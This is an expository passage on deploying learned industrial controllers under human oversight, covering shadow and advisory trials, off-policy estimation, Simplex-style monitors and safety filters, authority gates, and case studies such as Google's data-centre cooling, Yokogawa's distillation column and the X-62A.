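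Ali and colleagues measure the share of large departures from the existing controller that point in the physically right direction. The rule u = −5x would score 100% on this measure. They also measure how far the commands are from the existing controller's, which would be more likely to expose the problem with that rule.

Safety limits can also hide how the learned controller would behave if it were in charge. The hotel controller may move a valve by at most 10 percentage points from the last command that was carried out, whichever controller issued it. If the existing controller holds a valve at 20% and the learned one wants 80%, the learned one's logged command will be 30% at every step. If the learned controller were in charge, it would reach 80% after six steps.

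Ali and colleagues conclude that their evidence, including a sixty-day replay of recorded data, establishes that the controller is fit to take over, but that only an active pilot can show whether it performs better. They are right about the pilot but overstate what their evidence establishes, because neither a replay nor a shadow trial lets the controller's commands affect the next state. *LC-Opt* (2025), which plans a shadow stage for controllers that cool data centres, similarly expects operators to verify performance at that stage without any risk, but they could verify only the commands, not the temperatures those commands would have produced.

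### Estimating performance from logged data

If the existing controller sometimes varies its commands at random, engineers can estimate, without a plant model, how another controller would have performed. They again use importance sampling, but here the weights correct for the different controller instead of altered disturbances.

The probability of a record is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability that the controller issues each command, and the probability that the plant responds as it did. The plant's factors are the same for both controllers, so they cancel when engineers divide one probability by the other. The weight of record i is therefore

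ρᵢ = Πₜ π_new(uₜ|xₜ) / π_old(uₜ|xₜ)

where π(u|x) is the probability that a controller issues command u in state x. If Cᵢ is the total cost of record i, the estimated cost of the new controller is

(1/N) · Σ ρᵢCᵢ

Suppose that at x = 0.5 the old controller issues −0.5 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, while the new one would always issue −1. The cost of a step is (x + 0.5u)² + 0.25u², which is 0.125 for the command −0.5 and 0.25 for −1. In 1,000 records, about 100 contain the command −1 and get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The other 900 get a weight of zero. The estimate is 100 × 10 × 0.25/1,000 = 0.25, which matches the new controller's true cost. The engineers learn that the new controller would have a higher cost than the old one without letting it act.

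The estimate is valid under four conditions:

- In every state, the old controller has some chance of issuing any command that the new one might issue.
- Engineers know the probabilities with which the old controller chose its commands.
- The log includes everything that influenced both the choice of command and its result.
- The plant still responds as it did when the engineers collected the data.

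Most industrial controllers fail the first condition because they always issue the same command in the same state. The rule u = −x never issues the network's command of −0.6 at x = 0.5, so that command gets a weight of zero no matter how many records there are. Engineers can add small random variations to the old controller's commands, if the plant tolerates them, but the records will still cover only commands close to the ones it already issues.

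This difficulty remains when engineers train a model on the logs. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues had less than a year of records from a rule-based controller that seldom changed many of its settings. Their neural networks often made no use of the settings and still predicted energy use well from the weather and other conditions. To detect this, the team changed one setting at a time in the model, for example a water temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as cooling engineers would expect.

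Ali and colleagues found a more misleading version of the problem. Valves open because rooms are hot, so hot rooms and open valves appear together in the records. For some units, a simulator built from these records reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect of opening a valve.

The weighted estimate becomes less reliable as records get longer, even when all four conditions hold. If the old controller has a 90% chance of issuing the new controller's command at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance that a 20-step record matches throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Of 1,000 records, only about 122 contribute to the estimate, each with a weight of 8.2. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day, so at the same 90% rate a day-long record would almost never match throughout.

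| Agreement per step | 20 steps match | 100 steps match | 288 steps match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | Practically none |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 75% |

The method therefore works best for short periods and for controllers that differ little from the existing one. Engineers can use more of the data by weighting each step's cost separately, because the cost of the third step, for example, depends only on the first three commands. They can also train a network to estimate future costs from the logs, but Ali and colleagues treat such estimates only as a sign of whether performance is likely to improve or worsen.

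### Advisory mode

Advisory mode, unlike shadow mode, can show how the plant responds to the network's recommendations, because operators act on the ones they accept. If the network recommends 0.8 at x = −1 and the operator agrees, the next measurement shows how the real tank responds, and the network makes its next recommendation from the resulting level. Evonik's steam dashboard works in this mode, leaving the decision to the operators.

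A refusal is most useful when the operator gives a reason. For example, the operator may know that a customer is about to draw a lot of water, which suggests that the controller needs another input. The operator may also know of a limit that nobody wrote into the specification, or may no longer trust a sensor. Without a reason, engineers can't distinguish a bad recommendation from an unfamiliar one, and they never find out what would have happened if the operator had accepted it.

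A correction also records which command the operator preferred. If the controller suggests 0.8 and the operator enters 1.2, engineers can add the state and the operator's command to the training data. VIPER collects data for its decision trees in much the same way, except that a neural network supplies the commands. But operators can be wrong, and a controller that learns from all their corrections will copy their mistakes too.

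The results of accepted advice can also make the controller look more reliable than it is. Operators may accept its recommendations in routine conditions and take over in difficult ones, so the record will contain few outcomes from the conditions where the controller is most likely to fail.

Whitney and Melville include an advisory stage in their plan for the satellite. The plan has six phases:

1. Train and test the controller in a simulation of the satellite.
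2. Examine its behaviour in terms that operators understand.
3. Test its connections on a copy of the satellite's hardware on the ground.
4. Test them on the satellite in orbit.
5. Let the controller recommend actions, each of which a person must approve.
6. Let it act by itself, but only with types of action that people have approved in advance.

Whitney and Melville worked through the first four phases and left the last two for future work. The controller was not ready for those. It could choose to drift, turn the solar panels towards the sun or slow the reaction wheels, and in simple checks it kept drifting even when the battery was low. They had made the simulated satellite harder to keep working to teach the controller to react, but this improved its behaviour only slightly. Their work shows that a controller can run on a satellite in orbit, but it does not yet show that operators should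 take its advice.

### Over-reliance on advice

People sometimes follow automated advice without checking it, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was usually but not always right. These participants missed problems that the aid failed to report, and some followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted the aid. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Plant operators, unlike participants in a short simulation, know their process well, but they also have years to get used to advice that is nearly always right.

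A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that a controller's advice is good, partly because operators may accept recommendations without judging them. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are bad. An operator who accepts everything has an acceptance rate of 100%, while one who judges every recommendation correctly has a rate of 95%. If the controller gets worse and 200 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, the first operator's rate stays at 100% and the second's falls to 80%, so only the second operator's rate reflects the change.

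Engineers can test whether operators simply follow the controller's advice by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong in a training simulator and counting how many the operators refuse. This is a version of Jacovi and Miller's test for unwarranted trust. Engineers can also ask operators to enter their own command before they see the controller's. This takes more time, but ensures that any agreement doesn't come from following the advice.

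Low acceptance is ambiguous too. Operators may refuse good advice because it differs from what they are used to, or because following it is too much work.

### The operator-trust gate

At some car-parts factories, a learned controller has to resemble existing practice before it can run. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe this system, which their employer, Liveline Technologies, has used in production since 2023. Each product has its own plant model and its own control policy. When conditions change, the system trains several new policies and selects the one with the highest score:

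S = 0.3R + 0.2C − 0.5|Δ|

R is the policy's cumulative reward. C is C_pk, an industrial measure of stability equal to the distance between a quantity's average and its nearest permitted limit, divided by three standard deviations. Δ is the average difference between the policy's suggested settings and those in the recorded production runs. Gu and colleagues call the last term the operator-trust gate. They chose the three weights to fit operators' decisions at one factory, then used the same weights elsewhere.

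Suppose policy A has a reward of 0.8, a C_pk of 1.5 and an average deviation of 0.1, for a score of 0.24 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.49. Policy B has a higher reward of 0.9 and a higher C_pk of 1.8, but its average deviation is 0.5, so its score is 0.38. The system would select policy A.

In a six-month trial at one factory, Gu and colleagues switched the trust term off. Operators overrode 23% of the policies, although these had all passed the accuracy and stability tests. This suggests that good test results don't guarantee acceptance, but the evidence is thin. The trial covered 15 policies, and 23% of 15 isn't a whole number, since three policies would be 20% and four would be 27%. Three overrides out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 48%. Gu and colleagues also give no override rate with the term switched on, so the trial doesn't show how much the term helps.

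Gu and colleagues acknowledge that all the results come from the company's own dashboards, without an outside audit. They report that the learned policies improved C_pk by 28% to 45% over a simulation without active control, but by only 10% to 25% over a tuned PID controller.

The score measures similarity to past settings, not trust. If operators have always run an oven too hot, the formula penalises a policy that corrects this. The score may also miss erratic policies, because Δ averages signed differences. A policy that suggests ten degrees too much half the time and ten degrees too little the other half has an average deviation of zero and loses no points. Averaging the sizes of the differences would avoid this.

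The overrides are still useful. Gu and colleagues could have asked the operators to explain each one and checked whether the policy or the operator was right. A penalty on unfamiliar settings makes such disagreements less frequent but doesn't resolve them.

### Google's data centres

The best-known move from advice to direct control happened in Google's data centres, where the company began using machine learning in about 2014. Researchers from DeepMind, its AI company, joined later. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the team trained a set of neural networks on historical sensor data to predict power usage effectiveness, or PUE (a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use). Two more sets of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the system could reject recommendations likely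 to break a limit. Operators checked the remaining recommendations and carried them out.

In live tests, the team switched the recommendations on and off. On a typical day, PUE dropped when they were on and rose again when they were off, which is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. Evans and Gao report 40% less energy for cooling and 15% less PUE overhead, the energy a building uses beyond what its computers need. These figures imply that cooling made up a little over a third of the overhead. If a building used 0.12 units of overhead for each unit of computing, a 15% cut in overhead would lower its total consumption by 1.6%, from 1.12 to 1.102 units.

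The operators prompted the move to automation. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators had learned some better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. Their request was a good reason to automate the work, but it didn't show that the system would be safe without operators carrying out its recommendations.

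By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it predicted the effects of many possible actions and chose the one expected to use the least energy while staying within the safety limits. At that pace, an operator would have had to approve 288 decisions a day.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system discarded actions when it was uncertain about their effects. It checked the rest against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked them again. The other six safeguards were continuous monitoring, constant communication between the cloud and the site, automatic failover to a neutral state, smooth transfers, conventional rules as a backup, and an override that operators could use at any time. The operators no longer approved individual actions, but they still set the limits on what the system could do.

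When direct control began, the energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% below. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator, noticed that the system had learned to use cold winter weather to produce colder water. But as with Evonik's steam savings, other changes may have contributed. The gap between 40% for advice and 30% for direct control doesn't show that direct control performed worse, because the 40% came from switching the recommendations on and off, the 30% came from a comparison with historical data, and the team had deliberately restricted direct control to a narrower range of conditions.

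Sources disagree about whether the system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it, for lack of a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. Either way, the system learned from data to predict the results of actions, so it is hard to trust for much the same reasons.

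Luo and colleagues tested the method on a university campus and in a mixed-use commercial building. They alternated daily between the learned controller and a conventional one for three months and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the commercial building. These savings are smaller than those at the data centres, but the comparison is more careful, and the team had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand.

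The data-centre industry still cites the 40% figure from 2016. Uptime Institute warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites.

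## Giving the controller limited authority

Even after shadow and advisory trials, engineers can answer some questions about a controller only by giving it direct control. They can do this before they fully understand the controller, provided that something else keeps its mistakes from doing harm.

Suppose a faulty network controls the tank and always issues u = 1, a command to fill. At x = 0.8 the tank is too full, and this command would raise the level to between 1.2 and 1.4, depending on the disturbance. The table shows what three kinds of protection would do at this level and at the upper edge of the permitted range.

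| Protection | Command at x = 0.8 | Next level | Command at x = 1 | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Fixed command limit of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Safety filter | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Switch to the backup u = −x | −0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

### Command limits and interlocks

A command limit caps the size of a command or how far it can move from one step to the next. A limit of 0.2 would not affect the sound two-neuron network in normal operation, but it would make the faulty network raise the level by 0.1 per step instead of 0.5. Starting from the set point with no disturbance, the level would then leave the permitted range on the eleventh step instead of the third. The delay gives an operator time to notice, but it doesn't prevent the failure, because a fixed limit allows the same command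 whether the tank is empty or nearly full.

An interlock blocks an action under a set condition, whatever the controller commands. In the tank, a float switch could close the inlet at x = 0.95. The interlock should have its own sensor, wiring and valve, so that an error in the network, its computer or the main level sensor cannot disable it. According to Yokogawa (2022), the control system at Yokkaichi can work alongside such safety systems, including emergency shutdown and fire protection.

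Interlocks are a last resort because they often stop production. Engineers therefore add protection that acts earlier and keeps the plant running.

### The Simplex arrangement

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a protection called Simplex. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and a monitor that chooses between them. The engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller.

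In the tank, u = −x can serve as the backup because it keeps every level in the permitted range within that range. At each step, the monitor does three things:

1. It reads the level x and the network's command u.
2. It predicts the next level, x + 0.5u, and allows 0.1 in each direction for the disturbance.
3. It carries out the network's command if the result is certain to be within the permitted range. Otherwise, it carries out the backup's command.

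At x = 0.8, the faulty network's command gives a predicted level of 1.3, so the backup takes over and drains the tank. The next level is within the range whichever command the monitor selects, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The tank is safe with any network, as long as the equation, the sensor and the limit on disturbances are correct.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it accepts every command that passes the check, the faulty network will fill the tank from the set point to 0.5, the backup will drain it to 0.25, the network will fill it to 0.75, and so on. The level stays within the range, but the valves swing back and forth and wear out. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the backup in control until the level has been steady for some time or until someone has found the fault.

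### Safety filters

A safety filter changes the network's command only as much as safety requires. It carries out the command closest to the network's that satisfies

−1.8 − 2x ≤ u ≤ 1.8 − 2x

This is the same envelope used to prove the two-neuron network safe, but here a program enforces it while the tank is running. At x = 0.8, the worst disturbance adds 0.1, so the filter must keep 0.8 + 0.5u + 0.1 ≤ 1, which means u ≤ 0.2. It reduces the faulty network's command from 1 to 0.2. The sound network's command at this level, −0.96, passes unchanged.

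With several actuators, the filter chooses the permitted command with the smallest squared distance from the one the network requested. Checking a single step may not be enough for plants with momentum or delays. For such a plant, the filter searches for a sequence of commands that starts with the network's command, respects the limits and brings the plant into an invariant set. If none exists, it searches for a sequence that does both and starts as close as possible to the network's command. This is much like MPC and also needs a plant model and enough computing time at every step.

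The filter keeps the tank within its specification but doesn't correct the faulty network. It would have to keep overriding the network's actions, and the level would stay between 0.8 and 1. A stricter filter could act sooner, for instance through a barrier condition that lets the level move at most half the remaining distance to the limit in one step. At x = 0.8, it would allow no filling.

A filter suits a network that makes occasional small errors, because it preserves most of the network's behaviour. Switching to a backup is better when the network is broken. Engineers can combine the two by using the filter to correct isolated commands and switching to the backup after several corrections in a row.

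### Late switching and false alarms

Some monitors switch controllers when a measurement passes a threshold, without predicting what a command will do. The faulty network can raise the tank's level by up to 0.6 in one step, including the disturbance, so the threshold must be no higher than 0.4. With a threshold of 0.8, the level could go from 0.8 to 1.4 before the monitor reacted.

Delays make this much worse. If the switch takes effect one step late, the level can rise by 1.2 in the meantime, so the threshold would have to be −0.2 and the backup would be in charge even at the set point. Limiting the network's commands to at most 0.2 solves this problem. The level then rises by at most 0.2 per step, and the threshold can be 0.8 without a delay or 0.6 with one.

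Low thresholds cause false alarms. Suppose the monitor switches whenever the level is more than 0.4 from the set point, and each step has a 1% chance of a surge in demand that lowers the level by 0.6. The monitor will switch about once every hundred steps, even though a network that is working properly can recover from such a surge on its own. People who see many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms or turn the monitor off.

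Designers of the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system faced the same choice. The system repeatedly calculates whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground by rolling upright and pulling up. It takes over only when little room remains for this manoeuvre, because pilots would not accept a system that often interrupted intentional low flying. It can act this late because engineers know very accurately how the aircraft moves and how long it takes to respond. They would need a larger margin for a distillation column, whose behaviour they can predict less accurately.

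### Shared failures and states without a way back

A monitor can't protect against a fault that also affects its inputs. Suppose the tank's sensor reads 0.3 too low. At a true level of 0.8 it reports 0.5, so the filter allows commands up to 0.8. The faulty network's command then takes the true level to between 1.1 and 1.3. With the same sensor error, the backup u = −x still keeps the true level between 0.1 and 0.5 in the long run, because it steers the level toward the middle of the range rather than its edge.

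Errors in the plant equation have a similar effect. If the pump is 20% stronger than the equation assumes, the permitted command of 0.2 at x = 0.8 can take the level to 1.02. Engineers can allow for this by lowering the limit to about 0.17, but only if they know the equation may be wrong. If they use the same simulator to train the network, design the monitor and test both, they can miss a mistake in the simulator at all three stages.

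Even a small share of failures that affect both the controller and the interlock can make the interlock much less effective. Suppose the controller creates a dangerous situation once a year and the interlock fails in 1% of such cases. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once a century. If 5% of the dangerous situations result from a faulty sensor that the interlock also uses, and the interlock fails in all of these, the yearly probability of an accident rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. That is about one accident every 17 years.

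In some states no backup can help. Suppose the pump can change the tank's level by at most 0.3 per step and a customer can lower it by 0.6. If a surge comes when the level is below −0.7, the tank will fall below −1 even with the pump at full power. The monitor must therefore keep the level above −0.7. A filter designed for disturbances of 0.1 would allow the level to go well below that. If a valve is stuck, a backup that uses the same valve can't help, and only a second valve or an interlock on another pipe can protect the tank.

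Shutting down isn't always possible either. Engineers can close a tank's inlet, but an aircraft has to keep flying. An emergency plan that depends on manual control should include regular drills, because after several years of automatic control at Yokkaichi, fewer operators will have adjusted the valves by hand recently.

### Gates for widening authority

A controller's authority depends partly on what kind of command it may issue. In its description of the 2022 trial, Yokogawa distinguishes software that suggests target values to operators, software that enters targets for existing PID loops, and software that sets valve positions directly. In the first two cases, the PID loop still controls the valve. Direct control bypasses that loop, so it needs stronger protection.

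Engineers can also limit authority to certain loops, operating conditions, periods and sites. Widening only one of these limits at a time helps. If a team adds a loop and extends control to winter conditions in the same week, and product quality then drops, the team won't know which change to reverse. A new site needs its own trial even if the controller has worked elsewhere, because pipes, sensors and raw materials differ. Experience with connecting the software, training the staff and handling faults transfers more easily.

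A gate is a decision about whether to widen the controller's authority. As with a predict-first experiment, the people responsible should write down its conditions before the trial. A gate for the tank might look like this:

| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Present authority | Commands up to 0.2, levels within 0.4 of the set point, daytime only |
| Measures | Largest deviation, number of filter corrections, pumping energy compared with u = −x |
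| Thresholds | Over 60 days, no deviation above 0.4 from any cause, at most five corrections, at least 5% less energy |
| If it passes | Same limits, day and night |
| Rollback | Any operator can switch to u = −x at once, without asking anyone |
| Retesting | New weights, a new sensor or a new pump sends the controller back to shadow mode |

The trial should be long enough to support the claim made from it. If days are independent, 35 days without an incident rule out only an incident rate above about 8% of days, by the same calculation as for clean simulation runs. A full year without an incident lowers this limit to about 0.8%. Both figures are optimistic because real days are not fully independent. A calm month, for example, contains many similar days. A year-long trial also includes every season.

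After engineers retrain a controller, its old record still shows that the sensors, connections and backup worked, but not how the new weights will behave. Engineers should keep the previous version ready to run so that they can return to it if it still suits the plant, which may have changed.

### Yokogawa's deployments

Yokogawa developed its reinforcement learning algorithm, FKDPP, with Japan's Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. In 2019 it tested the algorithm on a laboratory system of three connected tanks. The algorithm had to control the water level in the lowest tank while a device randomly disturbed the flow. In 2020 Yokogawa tested the algorithm on a simulation of an entire chemical plant.

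The project at Yokkaichi began in August 2020 with a subsidy from the Japanese government. The column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, trained the controller in it, and tested it on past records, including how it would have responded when problems occurred. Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the next stage, in which operators entered the controller's valve settings into the control system by hand.

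The controller operated the two valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022, a total of 35 days or 840 hours. The plant kept its interlocks active and had planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. According to Yokogawa's announcement, people basically only had to monitor the controller.

According to the customer story, operators were nervous because the controller moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, and several phoned a colleague during the trial to ask whether they could stop it. Staff say they could simply have returned to normal operation, but an operator who feels the need to ask permission may lose valuable time. Google's operators, by contrast, could override the cooling system at any time.

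The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and on 30 March 2023 Yokogawa and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, announced the controller's formal adoption. By their own figures, it used 40% less steam than manual control, but according to a footnote this counts only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level. If that was, say, a tenth of the column's steam, the saving for the whole column would be 4%. The customer story repeats the 40% without this qualification.

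The two accounts also differ on what happened to the controller after the shutdown. In the announcement, the companies say the same control model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, and they present this as a sign of robustness. According to the customer story, a new and more stable version started in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown. Perhaps the companies meant other modifications in the announcement, or counted both versions as one model. If the version did change, the 35-day trial and the later record are evidence about different controllers, and the later record has to be judged separately.

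The plant's staff say the controller is 100% reliable, which no finite record can show, but their plans for it are more cautious. The current version keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they are developing a new one to reduce this to about 2%. If the new version doesn't work, they intend to return to the current one. They would also like to extend the method to the polymerisation process, which they expect to be difficult.

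Yokogawa started selling the algorithm as a service for separate industrial controllers in February 2023. When it released a new generation of its CENTUM VP control system in June 2025, Yokogawa (2025) cited the chemical plant as experience in combining the algorithm with CENTUM VP.

The next major step involved a different process and company. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit washes natural gas with amine, a liquid that absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. Steam then drives these gases out of the amine so that the plant can reuse it.

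The companies introduced the controllers in three phases, adding sections of the unit until they reached the core process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that engineers had first tested the controllers in a simulator against many disturbances and close to the operating limits. The plant's interlocks remained fully in place. Expanding by section is sensible because the controllers affect one another. If one increases the flow of amine, another may have to supply more steam to clean it, so a controller that worked alone may behave differently when its neighbour also switches to learned control.

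Initial results were reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use. These are vendor figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa's president said the results had already exceeded expectations, but the announcement includes neither a target set in advance nor the baseline for comparison. Engineer Live also writes that the algorithm works without predefined models, which is misleading because the controllers learned in a simulator, which is a model of the plant.

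Reinforcement learning became part of Yokogawa's standard product in November 2026. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of CENTUM that includes AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) gives more detail, but it is a weaker source because AI agents write the site's articles and publish them without prior human review. It reports that the learned policy runs in a block inside the same controller as the ordinary control loops, and that operators monitor it like a PID loop. The plant's operating company evaluates each policy before it goes into service.

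Le Fil IA reports that Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. Making the function standard removes much of the work of connecting a learned controller, but it adds no evidence that a particular policy is safe. Each plant still needs its own simulator, training and trial. The familiar display could make this easier to forget, because the block looks like a PID loop on the screen but doesn't follow a PID loop's simple rule.

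### A factory heating system

A smaller deployment in Germany shows that limits can keep a controller safe without making it useful. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has a boiler, two units that produce heat and electricity from gas, and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. A second tank is a buffer between the heat producers and the users.

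The engineers restricted the controller in several ways:

- It chooses among three options for each of the four devices, such as off and two temperature settings, which makes 81 combinations.
- Once it starts one of the heat and power units, it can't switch that unit off for at least three hours.
- It decides only every three minutes which devices should run and at what setting. The existing automation still operates the pumps and valves.
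- If the buffer tank gets too hot or too cold, the old rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back within its limits. In production mode these are 45 and 85°C.

The last restriction is a form of the Simplex arrangement. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real, rules | Real, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
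| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Running time, a measure of wear (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18%, although it switched the units on and off far more often. In the real factory, costs were about 4% higher than with the rules, and the heat supply fell further below its target temperature. Only CO₂ emissions were lower in both tests. This is a good reason to choose the measures in advance, because someone who looked only at emissions could have called the deployment a success.

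Engineers had calibrated the simulator with real data, and over two days its totals were within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. But several of the calibrated values were at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign that something in the model or the measurements was wrong. Errors in total energy are also a poor measure of how accurately the model predicts the temperature at a particular moment, which matters for the heat supply.

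In both settings, the controller kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging and never used the second heat and power unit. This steadied the temperatures but took little advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suspect that this happened because the controller lacked forecasts and its training gave too little weight to later rewards. The restrictions may also have contributed, since they can exclude the best option.

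Comparing the two controllers fairly was hard. In simulation, both started from identical conditions. In the factory, the engineers could reproduce the heat demand and the operating mode, but not the starting temperatures in the storage tanks. A controller that starts with a hot tank can use heat produced before its test began, which affects the results much more over three days than over 90. The total reward is especially sensitive to these starting temperatures. Costs and emissions per kilowatt-hour are easier to compare, but starting with a hot tank still lowers them.

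Three days are also too few to cover the usual range of prices and demand. The figures include any periods when the rule-based fallback was in control, so they measure the combined performance of the learned controller and the fallback. A better trial would alternate the two controllers many times, bring the tanks to similar temperatures before each run, and record how often the fallback took over. These results don't justify giving the learned controller more authority, though they don't prove that it is worse in general.

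### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft or pass control to experimental software. If the aircraft exceeds preset limits, a monitor disconnects that software and returns control to a safety pilot, who can also disconnect the software by hand. This resembles the Simplex arrangement, except that the backup is a person.

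Learned agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022, for more than 17 hours, according to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran the programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023, the agents flew practice dogfights against a piloted F-16, first from defensive positions and later from offensive ones. The aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. DARPA said the safety pilots on board did not have to take over during these dogfights, but it didn't say which side won.

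Between December 2022 and September 2023, the programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above about 13% per flight. Because the software changed so much, the flights are even weaker evidence of the final version's reliability. They do show that a team can revise and test learned agents quickly in a real aircraft when the protection around them stays in place.

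In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A for about an hour while it manoeuvred against a piloted F-16. The Associated Press reported that the aircraft had made only about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight. Kendall's ride showed his confidence in the aircraft and its safety pilot, but one more flight added very little to the test record.

To expand the programme, the Air Force intends to give the X-62A a radar so that agents can practise against opponents beyond visual range. It has also chosen six ordinary F-16s to convert into test aircraft for autonomous software, and the first of these arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024. Pilots will remain on board to start and stop the software.

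## Adopting at once compared with adopting in steps

A company that runs 1,000 similar tanks could install the two-neuron network on all of them in the same week. Every tank would benefit immediately if the network is better than the old controller, but any hidden fault would also affect every tank, and the company would have given up several ways of noticing and correcting it.

### What a company loses when every site switches

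Copies of a network have identical weights, so they share the same faults, whereas pumps wear out at different times and most keep working when one breaks. If the network drains the tank at levels between −1 and −0.98, as the faulty imitator of u = −x does, it will do so in every tank that reaches those levels.

Hand-written software can fail in the same way. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet. Engineers could at least read that program and see which sensor it depended on, whereas they have to work out the cause of a network's failure from logs and tests.

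Keeping the old controller on some tanks makes it easier to measure the effect of the new one. Suppose pumping energy falls from 100 to 94 units per tank in the tanks switched to the network. If it also falls from 100 to 97 over the same months in tanks still running u = −x, perhaps because customers drew less water, the network accounts for only three of the six units. After a failure, engineers can also swap controllers between two tanks and see whether the problem moves with the network or stays with the tank. Neither check is possible once every tank runs the network, unless the company switches some of them back.

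Operators lose practice too. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to handle rare, abnormal situations but takes away the daily work that would prepare them. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. If plant operators are similar, they will remember how to set a valve but may struggle to work out what the plant is doing.

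When sites switch one after another, operators at the remaining conventional sites still practise every day and can help elsewhere. Once the last site switches, no such operators are left, so adopting in steps delays the loss of skill but doesn't prevent it.

### A hidden fault at 1,000 sites

Suppose the network has a fault that appears once per 100 site-months, meaning once a month on average across 100 sites. If the company adopts the network at all 1,000 sites at once, it should expect ten failures in the first month. If it starts with ten sites and runs them for ten months, it should expect one failure, and the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The other 990 sites go without the network's benefit for those ten months, or 9,900 site-months in total.

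The 37% chance of missing the fault matters because the company would then install the faulty controller everywhere. The table compares four plans up to the end of the first month at full scale, assuming that engineers remove the fault at the end of any stage in which it appears.

| Plan | Chance of finding the fault before full scale | Expected failures | Site-months without the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
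| All 1,000 sites at once | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 10 sites for ten months, then all | 63% | 4.7 | 9,900 |
| 10 sites for one month, 100 for one month, then all | 67% | 4.3 | 1,890 |
| 10 sites for one month, 100 for three months, then all | 96% | 3.3 | 3,690 |

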